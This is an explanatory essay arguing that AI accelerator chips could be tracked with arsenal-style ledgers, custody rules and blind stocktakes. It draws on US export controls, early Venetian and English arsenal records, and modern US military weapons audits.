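# Tracking AI accelerators the way arsenals track weapons: issue and receipt ledgers, custody rules and physical stocktakes

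## How do a stores ledger and a stocktake work, and why apply them to AI chips?

A stores ledger is a record of everything that enters and leaves a store. A stocktake is a physical count of what the store holds, checked against the ledger. Arsenals have long used the two together to keep track of weapons, along with written authority for every handover and a named person responsible for every item. Governments now have a similar problem with AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run large AI models. Governments restrict who may buy the most powerful chips, but mostly cannot tell who has them once they have gone abroad.

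### What there is to count

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for AI, multiplying large grids of numbers with many calculations running at once. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, a name that comes from its earlier use in video games), and the best-known maker is NVIDIA. Buyers usually get the chip inside a server, a computer that does work for other machines over a network. Servers sit in racks, tall metal frames with shared power and cooling, and a data centre is a building full of racks.

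One current product, NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, illustrates the nesting. NVIDIA sells it as a single platform, a whole rack with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). The rack holds trays, each of which is a computer in its own right. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a list of hardware requirements, gives each tray two CPUs and four GPUs, and ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, found 18 such trays in a rack made by Supermicro, which accounts for the 72 GPUs. Supermicro also makes the other common form, a server with eight GPUs, and fits up to 144 GPUs in a rack of these servers.

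A storekeeper could enter a GB300 rack in the ledger as one rack, 18 compute trays or 72 GPUs. The choice matters because the trays slide out. If the ledger lists only the rack, someone could remove a tray with four GPUs and the stocktake would still count one rack.

The chips have their own identifiers. Lenovo's *GPU problems*, a service manual page, reproduces diagnostic output from a tray with four GPUs, which lists a serial number and a separate unique identifier for a GPU. But getting that output requires a machine that is powered on and has working driver software. Someone doing a physical stocktake can record only what is on the outside labels.

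### Why governments want to know who holds them

The United States has been tightening export controls on these chips since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the aim is to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can get for frontier AI models, whether for military or civilian purposes. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, raises the broader worry that such models could be used by anyone for cyberattacks, biological weapons design and mass surveillance.

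The usual way around the controls is diversion, in which an approved buyer lawfully takes delivery of chips that then go to someone who could not have got a licence. In November 2026 the Commerce Department imposed new licence requirements on sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary had determined that these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

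Some of the rules also depend on quantities. In January 2026 the US government moved chips in the class of NVIDIA's H200 from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case licensing for China. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received (Federal Register, 2026). Under the November rule, as Morrison Foerster explain, suppliers need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of arithmetic speed, to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units each. Roughly 570 chips just under that ceiling would reach 12 million units, and they would fill about eight racks at 72 chips per rack.

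Applying a threshold like that requires knowing how many chips a building holds, which a ledger and a stocktake can establish. However, they can't show who logs in from abroad. This matters because BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, presents the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipment.

Even on the physical side, officials have little information. CNAS wrote in 2024 that exporters and the Commerce Department had "no reliable means" of knowing who had AI chips after export. Little seems to have changed two years later. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reported in December that the scale of chip shipments to China was still unknown, even after NVIDIA's chief executive had testified to Congress.

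### Authority, receipt, custodian, count

A storekeeper who wants to hand over a weapon properly needs a piece of paper first. This is the written authority to issue, an order from somebody entitled to give it, stating who may draw what. The storekeeper files it, so that an auditor can later match every departure from the store to a decision that some identifiable person made. UN CASA's *Stockpile management* (2012), a small-arms standard from a group of more than 20 United Nations bodies, allows only authorised officials to remove weapons from storage and requires each store to have a way of confirming who they are. (The module is still in use, now as part of UNODA's *Modular Small Arms Control Implementation Compendium*, the collection that the UN's disarmament office maintains.)

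Whoever receives the weapon then signs for it. UN CASA recommend a register that records the name and signature, the date and time of issue and return, the make, model and serial number, and the purpose. A more recent procedure from the United Nations (2026) has a similar list for weapons registries, but it tracks ammunition by lot, batch and quantity, without numbering individual rounds. An accelerator already comes with a serial number, so in this respect it is closer to a rifle than to a cartridge.

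When a soldier signs for a musket, responsibility for it passes from the storekeeper to the soldier. If every transfer is signed for, each item always has exactly one custodian, so there is one person to ask if it goes missing. For the same reason, UN CASA recommends a complete count, by serial number, whenever the keys to a store pass permanently from one key custodian to another. Without that count, the new custodian inherits any shortage the predecessor left, and nobody can later work out under which custodian the weapons went missing.

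People can make false entries in these records, so the stock also has to be counted periodically. The UN standard makes regular checks compulsory and recommends how often to do them. A small unit armoury should count its weapons by quantity every day, and a large depot every week. Both should check all of their stock by serial number every six months, and some of it in between.

A storekeeper who guards the stock, writes the ledger and also carries out the stocktake can make the figures agree whatever is on the shelf, so UN CASA wants different people to do the storekeeping, accounting and auditing. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied seven large companies, including Boeing and FedEx, and its *Executive Guide* (2002) similarly recommends that nobody combine custody of the goods, recording of transactions and approval of adjustments. Of eight company sites that counted their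 stock in rotation, five used dedicated counters with no warehouse duties. The other three let warehouse staff count, but only blind, meaning without knowing how many items the ledger showed.

A stocktake can be worthless unless it is blind, because counters who can see the ledger's figure may copy it instead of counting, and a copied figure will always match the ledger. GAO's 1999 report *Financial Management* describes staff at US military depots looking up the expected quantity in the computer before and during sample counts, against their own instructions. One variance, worth $1.3 million, would have gone undetected if the auditors had not insisted that somebody physically count the items.

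### The arithmetic of a shortage

The sums themselves are simple:

*opening stock + receipts and returns − issues − write-offs = book balance*

*book balance − count = discrepancy*

An imaginary store begins the year with 1,200 muskets. It receives 300 new ones from the maker and gets 80 back from the regiments. It issues 450 and writes off 20 that have burst or been lost in a river. The book balance is 1,200 + 300 + 80 − 450 − 20 = 1,110. Somebody counts the muskets and finds 1,104, so six are unaccounted for.

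A gap between the ledger and the shelves can arise without theft. GAO lists the ordinary causes as items the counters left out, miscounts, recording errors and cutoff errors, in which the ledger and the count reflect different points in time. Suppose six muskets were issued on the morning of the count, but the clerk did not enter the issue until that afternoon. A counter who compared the shelf after the handover with the ledger from before it would find a shortage of six, although nothing was missing. The shortage would also be six if the muskets were on the armourer's bench in the next room, or if the storekeeper had sold them. The discrepancy does not show which of these happened, so it can only be the start of an inquiry.

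A write-off needs approval from someone who does not hold the keys, because otherwise the storekeeper could correct the books without an inquiry. If the storekeeper changes the write-offs from 20 to 26, the balance falls to 1,104 and matches the count, and nobody looks for the six missing muskets. UN CASA goes further and forbids anyone to attribute a lost weapon to an accounting discrepancy until an investigation has ruled out theft.

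How much a discrepancy of six items matters depends on what the store holds. Six muskets are about half of one percent of the balance, so the ledger is roughly 99.5 percent accurate. GAO reports that experts agree companies should aim for 95 percent or better, and the sites that set such targets chose between 95 and 98. That is a demanding goal for sparkplugs, but if the target means a share of units, 95 percent would allow about 55 muskets to disappear. Anyone running a register of AI chips has to decide whether to hold it to the standard for sparkplugs or the one for muskets, and the answer is not obvious.

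A surplus also needs explaining. If the count came to 1,116, the store would hold six muskets not recorded in any ledger, and someone could remove them without causing a shortfall against the ledger.

The 450 issued muskets are no longer in the store's count, but they should appear as receipts in the regiments' own ledgers. Checking that the store's 450 issues match the regiments' 450 receipts is called reconciliation, the comparison of one ledger with another. Counting the store's stock can't confirm that the regiments still have the muskets, so someone has to visit the regiments to check. Nearly all the AI chips of interest have likewise left the manufacturer's warehouse, and even a perfect count there would tell the manufacturer nothing about a server it sold two years ago.

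### Counting things and counting numbers

So far the counter has only counted the muskets, without checking which ones they are. A good counter can do this quickly and often, but the method has a weakness that even careful counting can't fix.

Suppose a thief takes ten good muskets from the racks and leaves ten wrecks in their place. The ledger balance and the count are both 1,110, so the stocktake reveals nothing wrong. Suppose instead that the regiments sent back 86 muskets, the clerk entered 80, and someone stole six. The store holds 1,200 + 300 + 86 − 450 − 20 − 6 = 1,110, which still matches the balance because the theft and the clerk's mistake cancel out.

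If every musket has its own number, and the ledger lists the numbers, the counter can do better. The check now produces two lists: numbers that ought to be in the store and are absent, and numbers that are in the store and ought not to be. The old discrepancy is just the length of the one list minus the length of the other:

*discrepancy = missing numbers − unexpected numbers*

A count by quantity gives only the difference between the number of muskets in the ledger and the number found. A difference of zero could mean that all is well, or that ten muskets are missing and ten others were found that aren't in the ledger. Even the original shortage of six could be nine missing muskets and three unrecorded ones.

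| What happened | Discrepancy by quantity | Missing numbers | Unexpected numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six muskets stolen | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ten good muskets swapped for ten wrecks | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Six stolen, six returns never entered | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten swapped, and the wrecks stamped with the old numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why serial numbers catch only some substitution. A number identifies only the part it is stamped on, so a thief can pass the check by copying it onto a wrecked weapon, or by leaving the numbered barrel and taking the firing mechanism. A server can likewise pass with the right label on its case and the wrong chips inside, or none. Opening the case settles the matter but takes time. As a compromise, UN CASA recommends putting tamper-disclosing seals on the locks of crates and racks, so that fewer need to be opened at each check. The person counting then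 relies on the seal, which is fine as long as seals are harder to forge than labels.

A ledger records who has custody, according to the people who signed it. Even if every number is accurate, a stocktake tests that record only for one place on one day. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An inspector who checked every serial number before the chips left could have accounted for all 2,400.

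## How did early arsenals keep account of weapons, and did their rules work?

Two state arsenals, the shipyard at Venice and the Ordnance Office in London, had adopted most of these controls by 1600. Their rules resembled the modern UN standard, but neither arsenal enforced them reliably. Officials in both places continued to miscount the stores and sometimes stole them.

### Venice and its 100 galleys

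The Arsenal of Venice built and stored the Republic's warships and their guns, powder, rope and oars. In October 1571 Venice and its allies destroyed almost the whole Ottoman fleet at Lepanto, and by the following spring the Ottomans had built a new one. *Shipbuilding and early forms of modern management* (Ari and Zan, 2024) describes how the shock led Venice to plan a standing reserve of 100 light galleys and 12 large ones. The yard struggled to build so many, so in 1580 the Senate ordered periodic written reports on the state of the reserve.

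The first report, by Andrea Querini, opened with a total of 146 light galleys, well above the target. According to Zan (2021), in *Il discorso del maneggio tra conoscenza, routine e impatti (sec. VVI-XVII)*, only 39 of these were new and finished. Another 71 were used and awaiting repair, and 28 were Turkish. The reports of 1591 and 1602 listed 100 and 109 new galleys, but 61 and 66 of those were unfinished. No later report in Zan's table reaches 100.

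The people who wrote the reports found better ways to describe an unfinished galley. From 1591 they estimated the months of labour it still needed, and in 1696 one of them measured progress in twenty-fourths. Zan (2019), in *History of Management and Stratigraphy of Organizing*, translates part of a 1633 report by a magistrate, Alvise Molin, who told the Senate that it had 103 light galleys, 58 of them new but not yet fitted out. Twenty of the 58 would be ready in four months, thirteen more would take 70 workers three months, and the other 25 needed long labour from more workers than the yard had. A senator could use this breakdown to plan a war, which the total alone would hardly have allowed.

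In 1586 the Senate had also ordered the Arsenal to carry out a stocktake every three years and to keep its galley production accounts in double entry (Zambon and Zan, 2007, *Controlling Expenditure, or the Slow Emergence of Costing at the Venice Arsenal*). These accounts had to record both the quantity and the value of materials and half-finished work as they passed from one unit of the yard to another. Until then the Senate had controlled the Arsenal only by limiting the money for wages, oars and other supplies.

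In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every movement twice, once as something given and once as something received. Suppose the timber store sends the galley builders 50 planks worth two ducats each (the numbers are invented). The clerk takes 50 planks and 100 ducats off the store's account and adds both to the galley's. If the builders signed for only 40 planks, ten went missing on the way, and an investigator knows where to start. The clerk also needs the ducat values to add planks, nails and rope together and work out what the galley cost.

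It is hard to tell how far the Arsenal obeyed the order. As evidence, Zambon and Zan offer Molin's report, written 47 years later, which works out the costs of a light galley and a large one in some detail. Double-entry accounts would have produced costs of this kind, so part of the order may have been followed. But Molin's arithmetic is doubtful. The Senate heard his figure of 25,000 ducats for a light galley, while the components, as Zan adds them up, come to 15,552. The difference is larger than the cost of the hull. Zan attributes it to a rounding error.

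Zan has also come to doubt whether these calculations were Molin's own idea. Molin may just have been reporting what the Arsenal's staff did routinely. That would be a better sign that the order of 1586 worked, because a routine doesn't depend on one clever magistrate.

The reports also lacked more basic figures. None gave the number of galleys the yard built in a year, and only four gave the number it had sent out over some longer period. Without those figures nobody could draw up a book balance. The reserve fell from 109 new galleys in 1602 to 65 in 1624, and a senator who had only those two figures could not tell whether the other 44 were at sea, had rotted, or had never been built past the keel. Baldissera Drachio, who wrote a plan for reorganising the Arsenal in 1586, made the same complaint. According to Ari and Zan, he wrote that the foreman of the carpenters, if asked about the yard's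 output, would answer that he didn't know. Ari and Zan think the Venetians learned to discuss management with sophistication while many of the problems persisted.

Most of the Venetian Arsenal's account books are gone, so nobody can use them to check whether the stocktakes took place every three years. Dal Borgo (2021), in *Le fonti relative all'Arsenale di Venezia conservate all'Archivio di Stato dei Frari*, explains that Napoleonic officials sold masses of Venetian papers as waste in 1812 and 1813. They threw out more than 32,000 items from the Republic's chief audit office alone. The Arsenal's own archive now holds 608 items from over five centuries of work, and almost no accounts.

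The surviving evidence suggests that the Senate never fully trusted the Arsenal's bookkeeping. In 1733, 1742 and 1752 it elected special inquisitors to examine all of the Arsenal's accounts, and from 1782 it kept such inquisitors in office continuously until the Republic fell. In 1755 the authorities put four of the Arsenal's governors on trial over shortages and disorder. The case filled four volumes, and everyone was acquitted a year later.

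### London: several officers, one store

The English Ordnance Office, at the Tower of London, bought, stored and issued munitions for armies and garrisons and, from 1569, for the navy. It divided the work among several senior officers, much as UN CASA recommends today. The Storekeeper had custody of the goods and the Surveyor inspected them. The Clerk of the Ordnance kept the books, and the Clerk of the Deliveries handled outgoing goods. The Lieutenant ran the Office and handled its money.

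Lewis (1976), in *The Office of Ordnance and the Parliamentarian land forces 1642-1648*, reconstructs how the Office recorded the weapons it received and issued. When a contractor brought in muskets, the officers tested them and gave the contractor a bill. The contractor exchanged the bill for a debenture, a certificate of what the Office owed, and a clerk copied the debenture into a book. The muskets stayed in store until someone with authority sent a warrant for them. Clerks copied the warrant and recorded the delivery. A Storekeeper who wanted to sell 100 muskets privately therefore had to get past the Surveyor's inspection, the Clerk's books and the file of warrants, or collude with the people responsible for those checks.

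The Privy Council, the monarch's inner circle of ministers, suspected for most of a century that the officers had done just that. The Council paid for much of the Office's extra wartime spending and kept sending commissions to find out where the money and weapons had gone. The commissioners usually began with an inventory. Lewis gives the following sequence.

| Inquiry | What the commissioners ordered or found |
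|---|---|
| 1553 | Examined the craftsmen on the payroll, and achieved little |
| 1567 | More detailed records |
| 1582 and 1589 | All records in duplicate, and books brought up to date every two months |
| 1598 | No records to leave the Tower; a yearly account of issues and receipts; regular examination of the books |
| 1619–20 | No issue without a warrant; yearbooks of warrants, contracts, inventories, receipts and deliveries |
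| 1626–33 | Repeated inquiries, including a report in 1629 that alleged mismanagement, fraud and excessive prices |

Lewis takes the repetition as a sign that the orders made little impression. That is reasonable but not certain, since the commissioners of 1619 also set out to confirm older rules, which would naturally mean repeating them. The payroll is a firmer test. The 1619 commission found that of the Office's twenty permanent labourers, some never worked, many seldom did, and none worked the whole year. It wanted them paid only for work they actually did, but there were still twenty labourers on the establishment in 1641. The separate post of Clerk of the Deliveries also survived, although the commission had wanted to abolish it, which would have saved a salary but removed one independent record.

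Lionel Cranfield, a leading member of the 1619 commission, later faced corruption charges himself. Parliament impeached him in 1624, after he had become Earl of Middlesex, and some of the charges concerned the Ordnance Office.

Keeping records in duplicate was a weak safeguard. Where two copies of a document survive from the 1640s, Lewis finds small differences in names, dates and quantities, and attributes them to careless copying. The clerks wrote up the ledgers from the original papers, sometimes months after the event. A second ledger helps if somebody loses one or tampers with it later, but it doesn't catch a false figure on the original paper, because the clerks copy that figure into both. Nor can anyone use a ledger that is months behind to check what should be on the shelf today.

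### The £7,000 charge and Heydon's remedy

In 1586, the year of the Venetian order, the Surveyor accused three colleagues, the Clerk of the Ordnance, the Storekeeper and the Purveyor of Materials, of embezzling more than £7,000. The ordinary allowance for the entire Office was £6,000 a year. If the charge was true, the officer who held the goods and the officer who kept the books had colluded, and dividing their duties had not prevented the theft.

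Lewis doesn't say that anyone proved the accusation, and places it in a series of quarrels linked to national politics. Accusing colleagues became something of a tradition at the Tower, even among junior clerks. Divided duties are meant to produce accusations, because each officer can see part of what the others are doing. But when the accusers are also rivals for jobs and fees, it is hard to know whom to believe. Tomlinson (1975), in *Place and Profit*, a study of the Office after 1660, warns that allegations of corruption in general need strong support before a historian relies on them.

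Lewis is more definite about one kind of fraud. Some goods bought for the stores certainly ended up with contractors, who sometimes sold them to the state again. Unless somebody recognised the goods, the second sale would have appeared in the ledger as an ordinary receipt of new stock.

Sir John Heydon, who became Lieutenant in 1627, gave the clearest diagnosis when he fell out with the other officers in the early 1630s. They told the King that they were following established procedure, and that Heydon's new bookkeeping methods were neither necessary nor important enough to justify a change. Heydon replied that their records were too unreliable to account for the money spent, and that only a regular survey of the stores could do so. He also accused the Storekeeper of conspiring with merchants to claim payment for more goods than had arrived.

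That accusation shows why Heydon wanted a count. Suppose a merchant delivers 80 barrels of gunpowder, the Storekeeper signs for 100, and they share the price of the other 20. The bill, the debenture and the receipts book will all record 100 barrels, so clerks who compare them will find nothing wrong. Counting the barrels in the store will expose the shortfall, unless the Storekeeper has already recorded a false issue of 20 barrels to cover it. Longer intervals between surveys give him more time to do that.

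Heydon was not a neutral witness. The Crown was claiming £8,000 from the estate of his brother, the previous Lieutenant, and Heydon suspected that the other officers had cheated him. This is a reason to doubt his particular charges, but the argument for surveys holds even if everyone at the Tower in 1630 was honest.

One of the rules did hold under pressure. In 1642, as the civil war approached, Parliament's commissioners for Ireland demanded munitions from the Tower. The officers refused, saying that only the King or the Privy Council could authorise a warrant. The House of Lords dismissed them, and in August Parliament demanded their keys. Four of the five most senior officers are known to have joined the King, so obeying the rule also suited their politics. The episode also shows that when people disagree about who has the authority to sign a warrant, whoever controls the building decides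 who gets the weapons.

### Why reform kept failing

Lewis's explanation is mostly about money. The allowance of £6,000 didn't cover the Office's costs even in quiet years, and the Exchequer paid it irregularly. The officers supplemented their incomes with fees and gratuities, some from the people whose deliveries they were checking. They held their posts for life under individual grants from the Crown, so they felt little obligation to obey the Lieutenant and were unlikely to lose their posts. No one clearly separated public funds from private ones. A Lieutenant could borrow the Office's surplus cash without necessarily breaking the standards of the time, and several Masters and Lieutenants ended up owing the Crown large sums.

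All this made the checks depend on the goodwill of the people being checked. The commissions could order the Clerk to keep a better book, but they could not make the job worth doing honestly. They also wanted to cut the Office's costs, which worked against giving its officers a reason to be honest. Lewis thinks the Ordnance Office was probably no worse than other departments, and that the commissioners may not have appreciated how hard its officers' jobs were.

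Officials of the time saw the connection with pay. A memorial of August 1667, which Tomlinson quotes, warned that no amount of severity would stop officers' irregular gains "unless their lives be rendered easy and comfortable to them by constant pay". Officials had an interest in making this argument, but Lewis reaches much the same conclusion three centuries later.

### What a ship's gunner signed for

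A printed form from the 1660s shows how the Office issued weapons to a warship. The form is an indenture, a formal agreement between two parties, with blanks for the date, the ship and the gunner's name. Most of the sheet lists everything the ship might need, from cannon and muskets to needles, thread and starch. Someone at the Office wrote a quantity beside each item. The master gunner signed to confirm receipt of the goods under a named warrant, and promised to return at the end of the voyage whatever the ship had not genuinely used. The gunner had to give the Office a true account of everything else.

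Say a gunner signs for 60 muskets and 100 barrels of powder. The muskets are easy, because at the end of the voyage there should be 60 of them. If 30 barrels come back, the gunner has to explain the other 70, and a gunner who fired 60 and sold ten ashore will be tempted to write that the ship fired 70. The form cannot prevent this, since the figure for powder used comes from the person with the most reason to falsify it. (A chip register would have an easier time. Nobody uses up an accelerator by running it, so apart from breakdowns the chips ought to come back like the muskets.)

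The Lord High Admiral, James, Duke of York (1663), tackled the powder problem in *Instructions and Rules To be duly observed by each and every Master-Gunner*, dated 20 April that year. The captain had to go through the gunner's account every week, or at least every month, and sign it, and the ship's other principal officers had to attest it. After a battle they had to survey all the remaining powder, including what was in the cartridges and the loaded guns, to work out how much the fight had consumed. If a gunner died at sea, the captain had to order a count immediately, and its result became the next gunner's opening balance.

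At the end of the voyage, the captain had to lock the powder room until an official came to count what was left, a count known as a "remain". The gunner had to hand over the signed account before the count began. The Duke said this was to stop gunners from altering their figures afterwards to make the expenditure fit the remain. The rule is the reverse of blind counting, in which the person counting is not shown the ledger.

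The rules also let an auditor check a gunner's claims about how much he had fired. Crews could fire six shots at each gunnery exercise, with two exercises a week in the first month, one a week in the second, and one every two months after that. That makes roughly 72 practice shots in the first two months, so an auditor could question a gunner who claimed 200. For iron fittings, copper ladles and other things that don't perish, the gunner had to pay for any loss unless the officers were satisfied that it happened in service.

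These rules are good, perhaps better than some modern ones, but they relied on the captain and the other officers, who lived with the gunner for months and might have had a share in the powder.

### After the instructions of 1683

Charles II issued new instructions for the whole Office of Ordnance in July 1683. The Office's pocket guide from 1702, *An abridgement of rules orders and instructions*, covers the duties of the Surveyor General, the Clerk of the Ordnance, the Master Gunner and others, and the duties the principal officers shared. Queen Anne confirmed the instructions in 1702, and later monarchs down to George II confirmed or amended them. The instructions lasted longer than the work of the Elizabethan commissions, but that is little evidence of what happened in the storehouses.

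The Crown applied similar rules to distant garrisons. In *Instructions & Orders* (about 1688), King James VII and II told every commander of a Scottish fort to have a day-book kept of each gun fired, with the date and the occasion. The commander had to survey the stores every month and send in an attested account every six months. James also forbade officers to dispose of decayed or unserviceable stores themselves, which closed a profitable loophole. A 1679 report cited by Tomlinson describes a man who had resold decayed gunpowder to the powder-makers for more than £370.

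By 1717 the Office was also paying the Clerk of the Ordnance, Edward Ashe, to keep a check on the Storekeeper. Its accounts for the year to 31 March, printed in British History Online's *Declared Accounts* (1960), show that Ashe received a salary of £400 and a further £200 for house rent and for keeping a "cheque" ledger on the Storekeeper. "Cheque" is an old spelling of "check", and a check ledger is a second record, held by another officer, of what the Storekeeper ought to have. If Storekeepers alter their own books to hide a shortage, the two ledgers will not match.

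The extra payment addressed part of Lewis's complaint by giving the Clerk a reason to do the checking. It did not protect against the kind of fraud alleged in 1586, in which the Clerk and the Storekeeper allegedly worked together. The merchant with 80 barrels would also have gone uncaught if the Clerk copied the Storekeeper's receipt and nobody counted the barrels.

People did count the stock, but at irregular intervals. Tomlinson's notes mention general remains in 1679, 1683, 1686, 1710 and 1713, and the Office sometimes paid its staff extra for the work. The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Board of Ordnance* lists a very detailed survey of naval guns from 1688 and a survey of all guns at sea or in forts from 1589, so large counts began well before 1683. The guide also lists another set of general instructions to officers, from 1716.

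The Office's cash accounts remained unsettled for decades. When the Treasurer's accounts for 1716–17 closed, £200,506 in advances to various people was still outstanding, more than twice what the Office had spent that year. Nearly £17,000 of it dated from before July 1681. These sums were cash, not missing weapons, and some recipients may have spent the money properly but never sent in the paperwork. Even so, an office that leaves an account open for 35 years isn't reconciling its books effectively. Pay had improved only for some posts. In 1717 the Master General drew £1,500 a year, and the Surveyor General, the Clerk and the Storekeeper £400 each, but Tomlinson cites a complaint of 1741 that some under-clerks' salaries had not changed since 1660.

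The sources don't show whether thefts became rarer, because they don't allow a rate to be calculated for the years before or after 1683. From the earlier period there are individual cases. According to a letter of 1668, for example, a Chatham storekeeper was selling guns in Flanders. From the later period there is an "embezzlement book" covering 1701 to 1717. The Office may have kept a separate book because stealing was common, because it had finally started to keep track of thefts, or both. The instructions clearly did not end embezzlement. They may have made it easier to detect, but nobody has shown that they did.

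The last case in Tomlinson's notes dates from May 1718, when the storekeeper at Edinburgh Castle was exchanging good arms for bad ones. Neither a check ledger nor a count of the arms would have exposed him.

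## How do modern armed forces count their weapons, and what do audits find?

A count shows how many weapons are in a store but not which ones, so it could not have exposed the Edinburgh storekeeper who swapped good arms for bad in 1718. The US armed forces now check their rifles by serial number, and the people who look after the weapons are not supposed to do the checking. Auditors and journalists have tested this system several times since 1990. They found many wrong records and far fewer weapons that were provably gone, but wrong records also make it hard to prove that a weapon is gone.

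### One rifle, from delivery to disposal

The Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply organisation, has a single distribution centre for small arms, at Anniston, Alabama. When weapons arrive, staff there send the serial numbers to a register for the service that owns them and to a central register for the whole Department of Defense. The Army runs the central register, and was already responsible for it when GAO published *Army Needs To Improve Its Management and Inventory Control of Small Arms* (1980).

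Each movement of a rifle should produce two reports of its serial number, one on shipment and one on receipt, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's flow chart *MILSTRAP Small Arms Serial Number Registration and Reporting*. If only the first report arrives, someone can start asking where the rifle is. The agency's *Procedures for Serially Managed Materiel Requiring Owner Visibility* (2024) sets similar rules for many kinds of property, including tritium sources and cryptographic equipment. The owner and the storage site must both keep records of the serial number until the item is destroyed or shipped out of the Defense Department's control. These rules also cover small arms, but a footnote suspends them for weapons until reporting moves to the military's standard logistics messages.

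When the rifle reaches a unit, a clerk enters it in the property book, the Army's name for a unit's ledger. The U.S. Army regulation *Property Accountability* (2023) governs property from request and receipt to issue and turn-in. The unit's commander signs a hand receipt, a list of items for which the signer is responsible, and subordinates sign further hand receipts for their share. *ParaLine to transform property accountability, give time back to Soldiers* (Grant, 2026) describes a new Army app that is replacing three-ring binders. A soldier scans an item's barcode (the scan reads only the label), confirms the serial number and signs on a tablet, and the app updates the hand receipts. Some units in the trial cut the time spent on this work by 80 percent.

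The Department of Defense's *Physical Security of Sensitive Conventional Arms, Ammunition, and Explosives (AA&E)* (2012, last amended in 2020) requires units to check every weapon by serial number every month and bases to do the same every six months. Depots must count everything once a year, but the manual doesn't mention serial numbers for them. The manual is still in use, and the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued a supplement to it, under the same title, in February. The UN small-arms standard recommends a serial-number check every six months for both small armouries and large depots, so the American rules are stricter for the arms room and looser for the depot. The UN standard also recommends daily or weekly counts by quantity, which the manual's inventory rules don't include.

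The armorer, who looks after the unit's arms room, should not do the monthly count. Neither should anyone who is allowed to enter the room alone or who did the previous month's count. Barton Community College's *Practical Exercise Solution*, an answer sheet for students of Army supply, treats the rule about armorers as an absolute ban. Because the counter changes every month, a thief needs a different accomplice each month or a counter who misses the theft.

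When the keys to the arms room change hands, the outgoing and incoming custodians must both take part in a weapons count. The UN standard calls for a complete count only when the handover is permanent, while the Pentagon calls for one at every transfer of custody.

If the June count comes up one rifle short, the unit has 72 hours from the discovery to file a digital report under the U.S. Army's *Army Dir 2023-07 Arms, Ammunition, and Explosives Accountability* (2023). The system sends copies to the military police, the central register and the Army's logistics operations centre at the same time. The police then enter the rifle in the FBI's national crime database. A single missing rifle triggers this process, but the threshold for small-calibre ammunition is 1,000 rounds. The Army wrote the directive as a stopgap until it could add its provisions to the permanent regulations.

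As under the UN standard, nobody may write the loss off as a bookkeeping error until an investigation has ruled out theft. The Department of Defense's *Financial Liability for Government Property Lost, Damaged, Destroyed, or Stolen* (2025) requires an investigation for ordinary equipment worth $5,000 or more, and for sensitive property regardless of cost. The investigator must establish what happened, how, where and when, who was involved, and whether there is evidence of negligence or misconduct. The test for negligence is whether a reasonably prudent person would have acted the same way.

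A soldier who loses ordinary equipment can sometimes avoid the formal paperwork by paying for it in full. This isn't allowed for sensitive items such as rifles, because a soldier could then in effect buy one by reporting it lost. According to a U.S. Army legal information sheet, personal liability is usually limited to one month's basic pay, but a soldier may owe the full value of a personal weapon.

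At the end of its service life, the rifle goes back to Anniston. In the Defense Logistics Agency's *Small Arms Disposal Process*, the unit first reports the shipment to the register. Staff at Anniston then check the serial number on the rifle against the paperwork before they accept the rifle and update the register.

### Eight weapons at Fort Stewart

GAO's *Fort Stewart Accountability Over Inventory and Equipment* (1992) reports that after counts in 20 of the 24th Infantry Division's arms rooms, division personnel could not locate four M16 rifles and four pistols listed in the property books. They later found three of the pistols within the division and learned that it had transferred the fourth to a depot. They never satisfactorily explained the missing rifles.

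So four of the eight apparent losses were errors in the records, and the other four may have been real. Telling them apart took further searching, because all eight looked the same at the end of the count.

GAO also found that the division did not always enter weapons in the property book when they arrived. This is the worse of the two faults, because a monthly count against the property book cannot show that a rifle that was never entered is missing.

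### Thousands of missiles too many, and too few

GAO's *Inventory Management* (1994) reports a much larger count, covering three types of handheld missile: the Stinger and Redeye, which can destroy aircraft, and the Dragon, which pierces armour. Between May 1992 and April 1993 the auditors visited all 78 land-based storage sites worldwide, counted every container and wrote down its serial number by hand. They compared their totals with the records of the item managers, the officials who oversee each type of missile for a whole service.

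| Missile | GAO's count | Item managers' records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | 36,216 | 28,484 | 7,732 too many |
| Dragon | 40,359 | 50,103 | 9,744 too few |
| Redeye | 7,983 | 2,753 | 5,230 too many |

The three rows add up to 84,558 missiles counted and 81,340 on record, a surplus of about 4 percent. The records were wrong by 22,706 missiles, but most of the errors cancelled out, so the totals alone could make the records look tolerable.

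The storage sites' own records were more accurate, but 31 of the 78 sites still had incorrect figures, with errors ranging from one missile to several hundred. After the auditors finished at one site, staff phoned to say they had found 70 more missiles in another storage building.

GAO found many mundane explanations for discrepancies in the missile records. Some units reported their stocks wrongly or not at all. The Stinger had 22 stock numbers, and units unsure which one applied sometimes left missiles out of their reports. Missiles also disappeared from the records when someone removed parts for testing. Some containers had serial numbers written in chalk that had partly rubbed off, and others had a barcode that did not match the stencilled number. At one factory, contractor employees had deleted 130 serial numbers from the database to make it match the number of missiles they believed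 were there.

GAO could not say how many missiles were missing because the services had no reliable book balance, a problem the Venetian Senate also had with its galleys. Over the years the services had collected figures for missiles produced, fired, destroyed, sold and transferred, but they considered these unreliable and said they could no longer reconstruct them.

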